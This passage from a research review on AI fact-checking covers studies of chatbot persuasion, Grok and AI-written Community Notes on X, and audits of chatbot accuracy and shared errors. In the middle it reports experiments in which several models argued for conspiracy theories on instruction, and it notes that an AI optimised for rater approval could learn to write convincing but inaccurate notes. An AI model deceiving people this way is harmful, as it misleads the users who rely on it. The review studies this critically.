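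Rani and colleagues conclude that the AI undermined people's independent judgement. The study can't establish this because it had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People may have been bored or tired by the end of the third 40-minute session. The researchers also split the items across the three sessions, so the later items may have been harder.

Scores at the start of each session, before any help, are a better measure of lasting skill. They fell by 6.8 points over the month, which could be due to chance. Accuracy after using the AI fell faster, by 7.7 points per session compared with 3.5, but the margins of error are wide enough that this difference could also be due to chance.

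The study was also small. It used 49 items, and each person judged only four new ones alone per session, so a single mistake lowered their score by 25 points. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and ten failed attention checks. The researchers had started with 55 items but removed six that the AI had misjudged. This made the AI unusually reliable, which probably inflated the gain. It also means the study cannot show how participants would have responded to the AI's mistakes.

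The fall does support the more modest conclusion that a month of persuasive AI help did not visibly teach people to spot fakes, although some participants believed it had. Loss of skill remains plausible, and Rani and colleagues cite a study in which doctors became worse at detecting cancer unaided after using an AI tool.

### Why conversations with AI change beliefs

Rani and colleagues adapted their chatbot from one that Costello, Pennycook and Rand introduced in *Science* in 2024 to talk people out of conspiracy theories. In that study, the chatbot's effect on belief lasted at least two months. In *Just the Facts* (2026), the same three researchers changed the conversation one feature at a time to find out why it works. In their first experiment, 1,290 people described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why. They then rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, before and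 after talking to the AI.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| AI told to be brief, which halved the length of its replies | 13.8 |
| Researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Researchers said the AI would try to change people's minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

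Only the last change made a clear difference, although the experiment could have detected only large effects. Without evidence, the AI still said the theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to empathy. The instruction removed facts, sources and reasoned argument together, so the result doesn't show which of them matters most.

A second experiment, with 903 people, compared the conversation with a single message tailored to each person's belief. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the conversation, 11.8 after the message, and 1.4 after a chat about an unrelated topic. Reading one message therefore gave most of the benefit. People who distrusted AI also changed their minds, though somewhat less, so they were not just deferring to a machine.

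Conversations with AI can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue for or against it. Allowed to lie, the standard version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 points when it argued against it. People found the AI more informative when it promoted the theory. Telling the AI to use only accurate information cut the rise to 4.6 points, but the fall was still about 11 points.

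Of four newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually promoted the theories when told to, while GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them. A second conversation that corrected the false claims more than reversed the damage, but in ordinary life someone would first have to notice that the AI had misled the user.

### When the AI is wrong or unsure

An early experiment found no overall benefit from AI fact-checks. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them false (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024). Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, which correctly called 18 of the 20 false headlines false. Of the 20 true headlines, it called only three true and four false, and was unsure about the other 13.

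Seeing ChatGPT's fact-checks did not clearly change how well people could tell true headlines from false ones. Belief in true headlines that ChatGPT called false fell by 13 percentage points, and belief in false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9. Fact-checks written by people widened the gap between belief in true and false headlines by 18 points.

Newer models help more, mainly because they are right more often. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports two experiments in which 705 people rated their trust in headlines from 1 to 5 before and after asking a chatbot about them. The chatbot used GPT-5.1 with web search, and its verdicts were right 80 to 91 percent of the time, depending on the experiment, the type of headline and whether the researchers had given it a left-wing or right-wing slant. The table shows the average change in trust.

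| Headline | Chatbot's verdict | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True | False | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| True | Unverifiable | −0.63 | +0.19 |
| False | False | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False | True | +0.45 | +0.27 |
| False | Unverifiable | −0.49 | −0.66 |

For true headlines, a wrong verdict hurt about as much as a right one helped. An AI that is right nine times in ten therefore helps considerably, while one that calls four true headlines false for every three it calls true does not. Like DeVerna and colleagues, the later study found that people follow mistaken verdicts, and its results suggest that the AI has improved more than its users' ability to catch its errors. The chatbot's political slant made little difference.

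The high accuracy partly depended on work that fact-checkers had already done. He and colleagues took the false headlines from fact-checking websites and instructed the chatbot to cite such sites where it could. The chatbot might do worse on a rumour that no journalist had yet investigated.

### Verdicts, evidence and questions

An AI checker can show people evidence and let them decide. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences written by the Gemini chatbot. An AI fact-checker judged 87.7 percent of them correctly, compared with 75.1 percent for people working alone. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it scored 60.5 percent, and people did better. The researchers gave people different kinds of help with these sentences.

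People who saw the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict were right 86 percent of the time when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they did worse than people without help. People who saw only search results and quoted evidence improved from 71 to 79 percent when the AI's verdict, which they did not see, was right, and did no worse when it was wrong. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3 percent when the AI's verdict decided the cases where it was confident and a majority vote of people with this evidence decided the rest.

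The best kind of help changed with practice. In a later round, people from the same pool scored 82.7 percent without help. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, lowered it. Most of the experiments in between had included AI help, so it does not always erode skill. However, those who returned may have been the more able people.

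Evidence is useful only if people read it, and reading takes longer than accepting a verdict. In earlier experiments that offered links to sources, people clicked only 10 to 28 percent of the time. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) instead put two documents behind buttons beside each AI verdict. Of its 208 participants, 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. Among people who saw no written explanation of the verdict, 83 percent did so, compared with 55 to 57 percent of those who saw one. Participants used the AI's verdict 73 percent of the time when it was right and 36 percent when it was wrong, and explanations made no clear difference to these rates.

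People can also rely on AI too little. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten sets of decisions on subjects including skin cancer, deepfakes and news headlines. When the AI disagreed with people and was right, they switched to its answer only 34 percent of the time. The MIT participants changed their minds far more often, perhaps because their AI argued with them.

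Berger and colleagues propose that a person and an AI judge each case separately, and that a second person decides when they disagree. When they reconstructed this procedure from existing decisions, it was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate than giving people AI advice. It did worse in cases where the AI was wrong, and it needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases. A bank or newsroom might pay for a second person, but someone reading messages at home could not. The procedure might also preserve skill, since nobody sees the AI's answer before judging, but they did not test this.

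AI tools that ask users questions aim to teach them to judge for themselves. One example is LFTutor, which Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*. It breaks a user's argument into a claim, the evidence for it, and the assumption that connects them. The tutor asks for the evidence or assumption if either is missing, and offers a rebuttal only once the argument is complete. Twenty people rated it above ordinary chatbots, but the ratings do not measure whether they could later spot a bad argument alone.

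In the MIT study, people whose AI asked more guiding questions tended to do slightly worse on fabricated items during the conversation and better on new ones afterwards. This is only a hint that questions help, because the researchers tested many such patterns and this one barely reached statistical significance. They also did not control which people got more questions. A proper comparison would randomly assign people to an AI that asks questions or one that gives answers, then test both groups without the AI weeks later.

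### The case for letting the skill go

If an AI checker is reliable and always available, people may not need to be good at checking without it. They have little skill to lose in tasks such as spotting fake voices, where most do little better than guessing. In the MIT study, users gained 21.3 points when they had the AI, while their performance without it fell by 15.3 points. Even if the AI caused that whole fall, users would make fewer mistakes overall as long as they had it for more than about 42 percent of the items they judged.

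That calculation assumes the AI is as reliable as it was in the study and that every mistake costs the same. Someone who has AI help with the news but not during a threatening phone call could make fewer mistakes and still lose more money. To delegate safely, people especially need the tool, or another protection such as calling back, when a mistake would be expensive.

The AI must also be more accurate than its user on the kind of item being checked, and signal when it is likely to be wrong. Someone must then be able to take over, as people did with the sentences that were difficult for DeepMind's fact-checker. Most users can let their checking skills lapse only if fact-checkers and other specialists keep theirs. Users also depend on the honesty of whoever controls the AI, because they may find a misleading AI as convincing as an honest one.

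Optional AI help is useful only to people who ask for it. When DeVerna and colleagues made the fact-checks optional, about half of the participants opened nearly all of them, while the rest opened an average of seven or eight out of 40.

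## AI fact-checking on social platforms

On X (formerly Twitter), a user who doubts a post can reply to it, tag @grok and ask something like "is this true?" Grok, the chatbot built into X, then posts a public answer in the thread. X introduced this feature in March 2025, and the AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account.

A professional fact-check starts with editors, who choose a claim, investigate it and publish an article under their organisation's name. Community Notes, X's volunteer scheme, starts with a contributor who writes a short note on a post, usually to call it misleading. Other contributors rate the note, and X fits roughly this formula to their ratings:

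rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

X estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings, and in practice these viewpoints closely follow political lines. Suppose 90 left-leaning raters like a note and 10 right-leaning raters dislike it. A simple average would show 90 percent support, but X's formula attributes the split to viewpoint and gives the note about the same score as one that divided a balanced group in half. A note appears under the post only if it scores well after this adjustment, which normally means that raters who usually disagree with each other found it helpful.

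### What people ask Grok

For *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected 169,137 pairs of requests and answers from Grok's first three months in X's threads. People sought facts or context in 54.4 percent of the requests: they asked for information in 36.6 percent and asked Grok to verify something in 17.8 percent. In most of the others, they wanted an argument, a joke, a chat or a picture.

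Grok answered in a median of 2.68 minutes, but people asked it a median of 5.18 hours after the thread began. Most of the delay is therefore the time it takes for somebody to see a post and doubt it. The first displayed Community Note took longer, appearing a median of 21 hours after the post. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research showing that notes have historically appeared after a post has already received about 80 percent of its likes, replies and other engagement.

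A note displayed on a post reaches everyone who sees the post from then on, whereas the median Grok answer in the *Asking Grok* sample had 44 views and no likes. A Grok answer mainly helps the person who asked, and the next person with the same doubt often asks Grok the same question.

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two bots and were mostly about politics, economics and current events. Bobek and colleagues' figure of 17.8 percent is higher, perhaps because they studied different months, included other languages and sorted the requests differently.

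### How reliable the answers are

*@Grok Is This True?* reports that the two bots agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts they had both rated. On another 13.6 percent, one bot called the claim true and the other called it false.

The researchers also compared the bots with human fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time. Because experts also disagree about many of the posts, a disagreement with them does not necessarily mean that Grok was wrong. The versions of Grok that the researchers used through its API came closer to the human rate of agreement, and the remaining difference could be due to chance.

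The gap almost disappears in a newer version of *Fact-check?* from September 2026 (Wack and Warren, 2026). Across 188 posts, the Grok 3 model agreed with a fact-checker 57.9 percent of the time, compared with 59.3 percent for the fact-checkers with each other.

A comparison with Community Notes is less favorable to the bots. *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?* (Glauser, 2026) reports that, in an earlier version of the same research, the bots called true 21 to 28 percent of the posts that notes had found misleading. Some of these posts may have been literally accurate but lacked context, which is a common reason for a note.

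People who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while those who asked Perplexity were much more likely to be Democrats. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans, and both bots more often rated posts from Republican-leaning accounts inaccurate. Earlier studies with professional fact-checkers and crowds found the same pattern, so it is not by itself a sign that the bots are biased. The bots' ratings also cover only posts that someone chose to question.

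Renault and colleagues then ran a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans. Reading the AI fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. When the researchers named the AI, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Grok's owner, a company led by Elon Musk, can change how it answers, so some readers may be judging the owner as much as the evidence.

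### Doubts about true posts

Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok to verify a post. Leaving out deleted posts and posts that were replies, they had 29,294 questioned posts. Grok judged 19,042 of these to be either true or false, and it called 51.4 percent of those 19,042 true. If Grok was right, people who doubted a post were about as likely to be doubting an accurate post as an inaccurate one.

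Community Notes can help only with the half of questioned posts that are inaccurate. Contributors had written 2,981 notes vouching for questioned posts, but none could appear, because X's code displays only notes that call a post misleading. In 2022, X stopped assigning a status to notes that vouch for posts, after raters often said the post didn't need a note. It has since resumed scoring them and says it plans to let them earn the "helpful" status a note needs to be displayed. Raters seem ready for this, since 60.6 percent of their ratings of notes vouching for questioned posts were "helpful", compared with 50.0 percent for notes calling such posts misleading.

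Professional fact-checkers rarely confirm claims. In a collection of about 116,000 verdicts from 39 organisations, 8 percent were "true". One exception is Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions and rated 73.7 percent of the claims it checked true. Fact-checkers who choose their own targets mostly look for falsehoods, so a reader who doubts a true post has few ways to confirm it other than asking a chatbot.

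The 51.4 percent figure depends on Grok's own verdicts, which Wack and Warren checked by asking Perplexity about a sample of the posts. When Perplexity could reach a conclusion, it agreed with 84.2 percent of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8 percent of its "false" ones. Grok was therefore probably not answering at random, but both systems could make the same mistake. Grok also gave a mixed verdict on a fifth of the posts it answered about. It named or linked to a source in only 30.4 percent of its answers, so anyone who wanted to check the rest would have had to find their own sources.

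Most questioned posts had no note at all, and only 3.3 percent had one that readers could see. Displayed notes typically appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok, which by then took about a minute to answer.

### Two wars involving Iran

An AI checker is most useful in the first hours of a crisis, when few people have checked anything yet, but it has little reliable evidence then. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) examined about 130,000 of Grok's posts on the June 2025 exchange of strikes between Israel and Iran, from the first few days of the conflict.

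An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly in Tel Aviv, had more than 6.8 million views. The man who posted it insisted it was real and asked Grok to confirm it, but Grok contradicted him. Other users kept asking, and Grok gave 312 answers in all. Before a Community Note appeared on the post, 31 percent of the answers said the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Other answers placed the airport in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok sometimes gave opposite verdicts within the same minute, which a person who asked only once had no way of knowing.

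Grok began citing the volunteers' note within about a minute of its earliest known appearance. Its answers improved as it repeated their conclusion, although it still sometimes called the video real.

Live news did not always help Grok. It accepted another AI-generated video, of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv, partly because CBS News, CNN and *Newsweek* were accurately reporting Iranian strikes, although their reports did not address whether this footage was genuine. Grok also called the same account Iran's official military account in one answer and unofficial in another. It did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli agent living safely in Israel. In more than 170 answers, it consistently said it could not verify this.

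A larger war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a missile strike that day on a girls' primary school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff. Some users said that genuine footage of the school came from earlier attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checker, traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly cited its findings when people asked. The danger in this case was that people would reject real evidence, and Grok helped them recognise it.

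Grok mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on its first day and 214 times on the next. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560 mentions in 17 languages. ASL19, Factnameh's parent organisation, counted only answers that mentioned Factnameh, so these figures do not show how often Grok was right about the war. *Who gets Grokked the most?* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that Grok confidently spread misinformation about US strikes on Iran, and that X's head of product had resorted to correcting the chatbot in public.

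The evidence from the two wars differs too much to show whether Grok improved between them. In both wars, some of its best answers came after people had examined the footage, much as the chatbot that He and colleagues tested could rely on existing fact-checks. Mantzarlis advises against trusting Grok on a single breaking story, though he thinks research shows it may be right more often than wrong across large numbers of posts.

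### Whether Grok replaced volunteers

AI checkers may be driving away human checkers, which matters if the AI depends on their work. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, describes a study by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's launch to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. In the three months after the launch, people requested, wrote and rated significantly fewer notes than projected, and there were fewer contributors. Renault and colleagues also found a substantial fall in the number of notes. They suggest that people may use AI instead of Community Notes, but say their data cannot show that Grok caused the fall.

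Other causes are plausible. The projection uses only three months of data, and that period included a change of US president, which may have made people unusually active. The scheme also loses volunteers quickly. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) found that 46 percent of those who wrote notes in the first half of 2023 were still active a year later, and 29 percent by the first half of 2025. New authors had more than replaced those who left, so a fall in recruitment for any reason could shrink the scheme. Volunteers may also become discouraged because most notes never appear.

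Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more requests to Grok were no more or less likely to receive a displayed note, after controlling for the posts' popularity and subject. They conclude that the two systems operate largely in parallel. But every post in their comparison had attracted at least one request, so they could not see what volunteers would have done without Grok. The comparison also could not detect whether some volunteers had stopped writing notes altogether.

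### Notes written by AI

Since September 2025, AI systems have also written Community Notes, which human raters judge by the same rules as notes written by people. The share of displayed notes written by AI grew quickly.

| Period | AI writers counted | Share of displayed notes |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | All | 11% |
| Early January 2026 | All | about 18% |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Eight contributors | 50.3% |
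| June 2026 | X's own Community Writer | 52% |

The first three figures come from Indicator, which describes the rise as a takeover by a few anonymous bots. The last comes from *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), by Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who work on the scheme for the company that runs it.

Community Writer starts with posts that users have questioned, either by formally requesting a note or by replying with something like "@grok is this true?" It predicts which posts could get a displayed note, researches them and drafts several versions. Other AI models then reject drafts that look unnecessary, badly sourced or unlikely to be rated well. After submitting a note, the system checks the ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail. The largest list contained 682,889 posts over four weeks in June. The system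 submitted notes on 8,981 of these, and 946 posts got a displayed note.

Miller and colleagues regard AI notes as an addition to human ones, because the number of notes displayed each day rose by 86 percent in the year after AI writers arrived. Among posts with a displayed note, 42 percent had no note by a person and 30 percent had none by an AI. However, people may skip posts that already have an AI note. For every 100 notes displayed each day before AI writers arrived, there were 186 in September 2026. If the Community Writer still supplied 52 percent of them, everyone else, including other AI writers, supplied about 89. The number of displayed notes written by people therefore probably fell by at least a tenth.

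The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* found that people wrote a fairly steady 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026. Raters may have shifted their attention from these notes to AI-written ones.

The best test of the quality of AI-written notes is a three-month trial that Li and Bakker (2026) report in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Their AI writer used one model to search the web and X, and another to decide whether a post needed a note and, if so, write it. It published 1,614 notes between November 2025 and January 2026. Li and Bakker used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 notes written by people on the same set of posts.

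X displayed 13 percent of the AI notes and 18 percent of the human ones. But X let AI writers see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and had a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes. The scoring formula pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, the AI notes did better with raters on the left, in the centre and on the right, leading by about 10 percentage points among centrists. They also scored higher among people who had rated every note on a post, but this made no clear difference to how many would be displayed.

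R Street reports that 18.0 percent of AI notes were displayed, compared with 8.9 percent of human notes. This doesn't contradict the trial, because R Street compared all notes on all posts, and AI writers can concentrate on posts where a note is likely to be displayed.

Li and Bakker's AI writer sometimes corrected jokes and opinions as if they were factual claims. Among raters who criticized a note, 37 percent said the AI note wasn't needed, compared with 26 percent for human notes. The AI writer also had little or no advantage on posts about AI-generated content, the kind of post on which Grok struggled during the 2025 war.

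Raters judge whether a note is helpful, which is not quite the same as whether it is true. Miller and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which 97 percent of notes on COVID-19 and vaccines were entirely accurate, but the study predates AI note writers. An AI trained to win raters' approval could learn to write notes that are merely convincing as well as notes that are correct. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, listeners were poor at telling accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones. Regular expert reviews of displayed AI notes would show whether inaccurate notes are winning approval.

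### Who does the work

Asking Grok to check a claim takes little work and may also draw fewer personal attacks than arguing. *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X* (Caramancion, 2026) examined 100 replies that disputed false claims. Personal attacks followed 36 of the 50 replies that people made in their own words and none of the 50 that used Grok. But some people in the Grok group had only asked whether a claim was true, which is less confrontational than calling it false, so the difference may come partly from politer wording.

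In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied 2.2 million comments on 1,841 X posts that later received Community Notes. The first comment to dispute a post with reasons or evidence typically came after six minutes, while the first note was written after 9.7 hours. Software identified these comments with about 91 percent accuracy. Because the posts averaged about 1,200 comments each, some of the earliest "corrections" may be software errors, and six minutes is probably too short. Even so, commenters often disputed misleading posts long before a note existed.

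Volunteer raters do much of the remaining work. R Street calculates that each displayed AI note took 304 ratings, compared with 908 for each human one. AI writers reduce the rating work per displayed note, but people must still approve the notes. The AI writers also rely heavily on reporting by Reuters, the BBC and fact-checking organisations, whose staff do much of the original investigation. X pays for the computing and decides what its systems can display, including whether a note can ever confirm that a post is true.

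Public records omit many of these exchanges. Users can also check a post by tapping a Grok icon, according to Somatirtha in *Elon Musk's Grok Adds Fact-Check Button to Fight Viral Misinformation*, and studies of tagged replies miss those checks. Some public requests are also insincere. An AI model classified 24 percent of the requests in Wack and Warren's data as rhetorical or not questions at all, such as when a user tags Grok to mock the post's author.

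The logs also do not show whether the person asking believed the answer, opened a source or would otherwise have checked elsewhere. Renault and colleagues' experiment shows that AI fact-checks can change beliefs when researchers show them to people. But on X, the person asking may already have made up their mind, and a recorded view does not mean that anyone read the answer.

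## Audits of AI checkers and the risk of shared failure

If people ask an AI checker instead of checking for themselves, a single error could mislead many of them. This would require many people to rely on a few systems. Those systems would also have to make the same mistakes, or their owners would have to change the answers. There is good evidence that AI systems make the same mistakes, but it is less clear how many people rely on them for checking.

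### How many people rely on AI to check

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, and Alphabet said a month later that its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. These totals overlap, and they include people who want recipes, code or help with a letter. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that about half of American adults use chatbots and that about 42 percent of those users, or about a fifth of all adults, search for information with them. Most searches for information are not checks. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, about 10 percent of respondents use chatbots for news, and a third of that group, or roughly 3 percent of everyone surveyed, ask them whether a source is reliable.

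However, people also get AI answers they did not ask for. Google places AI summaries above its search results, and users cannot opt out. The summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions in an experiment described in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). *AI Information Synthesis and Content Polarization* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) cites a field experiment in which these summaries cut clicks on ordinary results by 39.8 percent. Someone who looks up a rumour may therefore rely on an AI checker without choosing to.

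### How often the answers are wrong

Error rates differ widely between assistants. In October 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good asked seven chatbots about the practical details of voting in the US midterm elections. McQue reports that 14 percent of the answers were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. If every chatbot answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the website.

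Voters could avoid many of these errors by going to their state's official election website. The States United Democracy Center found that ChatGPT and Google's AI directed them there less than half the time.

An audit's failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Forum AI asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, but only 36 percent contained a factual error.

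In May and June 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from their audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised the test. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports that 45 percent of the 2,709 answers had at least one significant problem. Poor sourcing affected 31 percent of answers and inaccuracy 20 percent. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing, compared with 30 to 37 percent for the others.

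The 20 percent figure is more relevant than the 45 percent figure for someone who wants to know whether a claim is true. The assistants also did much better on simple questions than on disputed or fast-moving ones. Excluding sourcing problems, 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had significant problems, compared with 48 percent of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. The assistants were improving, since the BBC's own figure for significant problems of any kind fell from 51 percent in its previous test to 37 percent.

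NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tests whether chatbots repeat false claims. Its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) found that ten chatbots did so 35 percent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier. In July 2026, NewsGuard and NPR asked six chatbots about 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran, raising each story twice, once neutrally and once as if it were true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

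NPR counted an answer as a success only if it was correct from the beginning. Meta AI, for example, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. The chatbot didn't mention until its sixth paragraph that it could not find official confirmation, and a hurried reader might never get that far.

Every story in the NPR test was false, so a chatbot that called everything false would have got full marks. Tests like this measure how often a checker accepts false claims, but not how often it rejects true ones. About half of the posts that people ask Grok to verify seem to be accurate, so a good checker must also recognise true claims. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, reports that Grok wrongly said a video of a London rally, shared by the Metropolitan Police, showed an anti-lockdown protest in 2020.

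Full Fact has since begun asking leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day. After ten weeks, its report *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* found that the chatbots answered many of the questions accurately and that none repeated the main false claims about sensitive civic subjects. But some gave outdated facts as current, or described rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. A few also gave inconsistent answers to the same question on different days.

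### How AI weighs its sources

An AI checker that searches the web also has to decide which sources to believe. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models a workplace chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. One source sometimes supported its figure with impossible statistics. In an example about customer retention, it reported a 95 percent confidence interval 0.06 percentage points wide from a sample of 2,400, when a genuine interval would be 3 to 4 points wide.

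When the models reviewed this claim alone, they identified the flaw at least 95 percent of the time. When they had to combine all four sources, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the statistic only 12 to 29 percent of the time. One called the interval suspicious but still gave the source significant weight. Across three subjects, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74 percent as much as valid ones.

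Telling the models which errors to look for helped some of them, but it also made them trust valid statistics less. Claude Opus 4.5's reliance on the source, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket scepticism, but the larger fall for impossible statistics suggests that the list of errors gave this model some ability to tell impossible statistics from valid ones.

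AI checkers may resist false documents well if somebody has already investigated the claim and its source. In *Attacks by Content*, Schlichtkrull (2025) gave 19 models misleading documents, presented as search results, and asked whether to include them in a summary for the user. Across 60 invented scenarios, the models chose to include 62 to 98 percent of the documents. When they also saw a fact-check and a warning about the source, 18 of the 19 included 10 percent or less.

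A Moscow-based propaganda network called Pravda published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard believes the network mainly aims to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, six of the ten chatbots repeated a fabricated report that Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. The report imitated a Romanian news outlet and used an AI-generated version of Grosu's voice (Euronews, 2025). Several of the chatbots linked to Pravda sites as sources. A user misled by one of the six who then asked another of the ten at random would have had a five in nine chance of getting the same false story.

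### Errors that models share

Models also make the same mistakes when nobody has planted false information, which makes a second AI opinion less useful. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, they matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for random choices.

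Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models from different companies. The 60 percent figure does not measure how often two models are both wrong. Some wrong answers also tempt people, so not all of the overlap is specific to AI.

Polling more models does not necessarily solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but incorrect models often outvoted the correct ones.

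Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how many independent opinions a panel is really worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Here k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. Kohli asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten models were equivalent to about 3.5 independent votes on a different set of judgments.

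The comparable figure for people in Kohli's main test was 5.8. But the test counted the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, which gives people an advantage, and many of the sentences were ambiguous. Neither study tested models that could search the web. Searching might make their errors less alike, or more alike if they all find the same bad source.

Suppose two AI checkers each judge 80 percent of claims correctly. If their errors were independent, the second would contradict 80 percent of the first one's mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.39, it would contradict about 49 percent, and when the two agreed, they would be right 87 percent of the time instead of 94 percent.

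Better models can reduce shared failures even if their remaining errors become more alike. If each checker were right 95 percent of the time and the correlation between their errors rose to 0.6, both would be wrong on about 3 percent of claims, compared with 10 percent in the first example.

### When copies outvote careful sources

Shared errors can also enter the sources that AI checkers read. Kuhle models an AI summary that reports the majority answer to a yes-or-no question across many papers. In a share s of the papers, the answer comes from the same AI. The other papers' answers are independent, and each is right with probability q.

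If the AI is wrong, only the careful papers can be right, and they make up q(1 − s) of the total. The summary is correct if this is more than half:

q(1 − s) > 1/2, so s < 1 − 1/(2q)

If careful papers are right 80 percent of the time, the summary repeats the AI's errors once more than 37.5 percent of papers (1 − 1/1.6) copy the AI.

The threshold falls if an AI also reviews the papers and prefers those that agree with it. Suppose it accepts every paper that matches its own answer but only a share r of those that do not. When the AI is wrong, the correct papers that survive amount to rq(1 − s). They compete with all the wrong papers, which amount to 1 − q(1 − s). The summary is then correct only if:

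s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r))

If the reviewer accepts half of the dissenting papers, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.2, or about 17 percent. The table shows what happens to 100 papers when the AI is wrong.

| Papers copying the AI | Right / wrong, no AI review | Right / wrong, after AI review |
|---|---|---|
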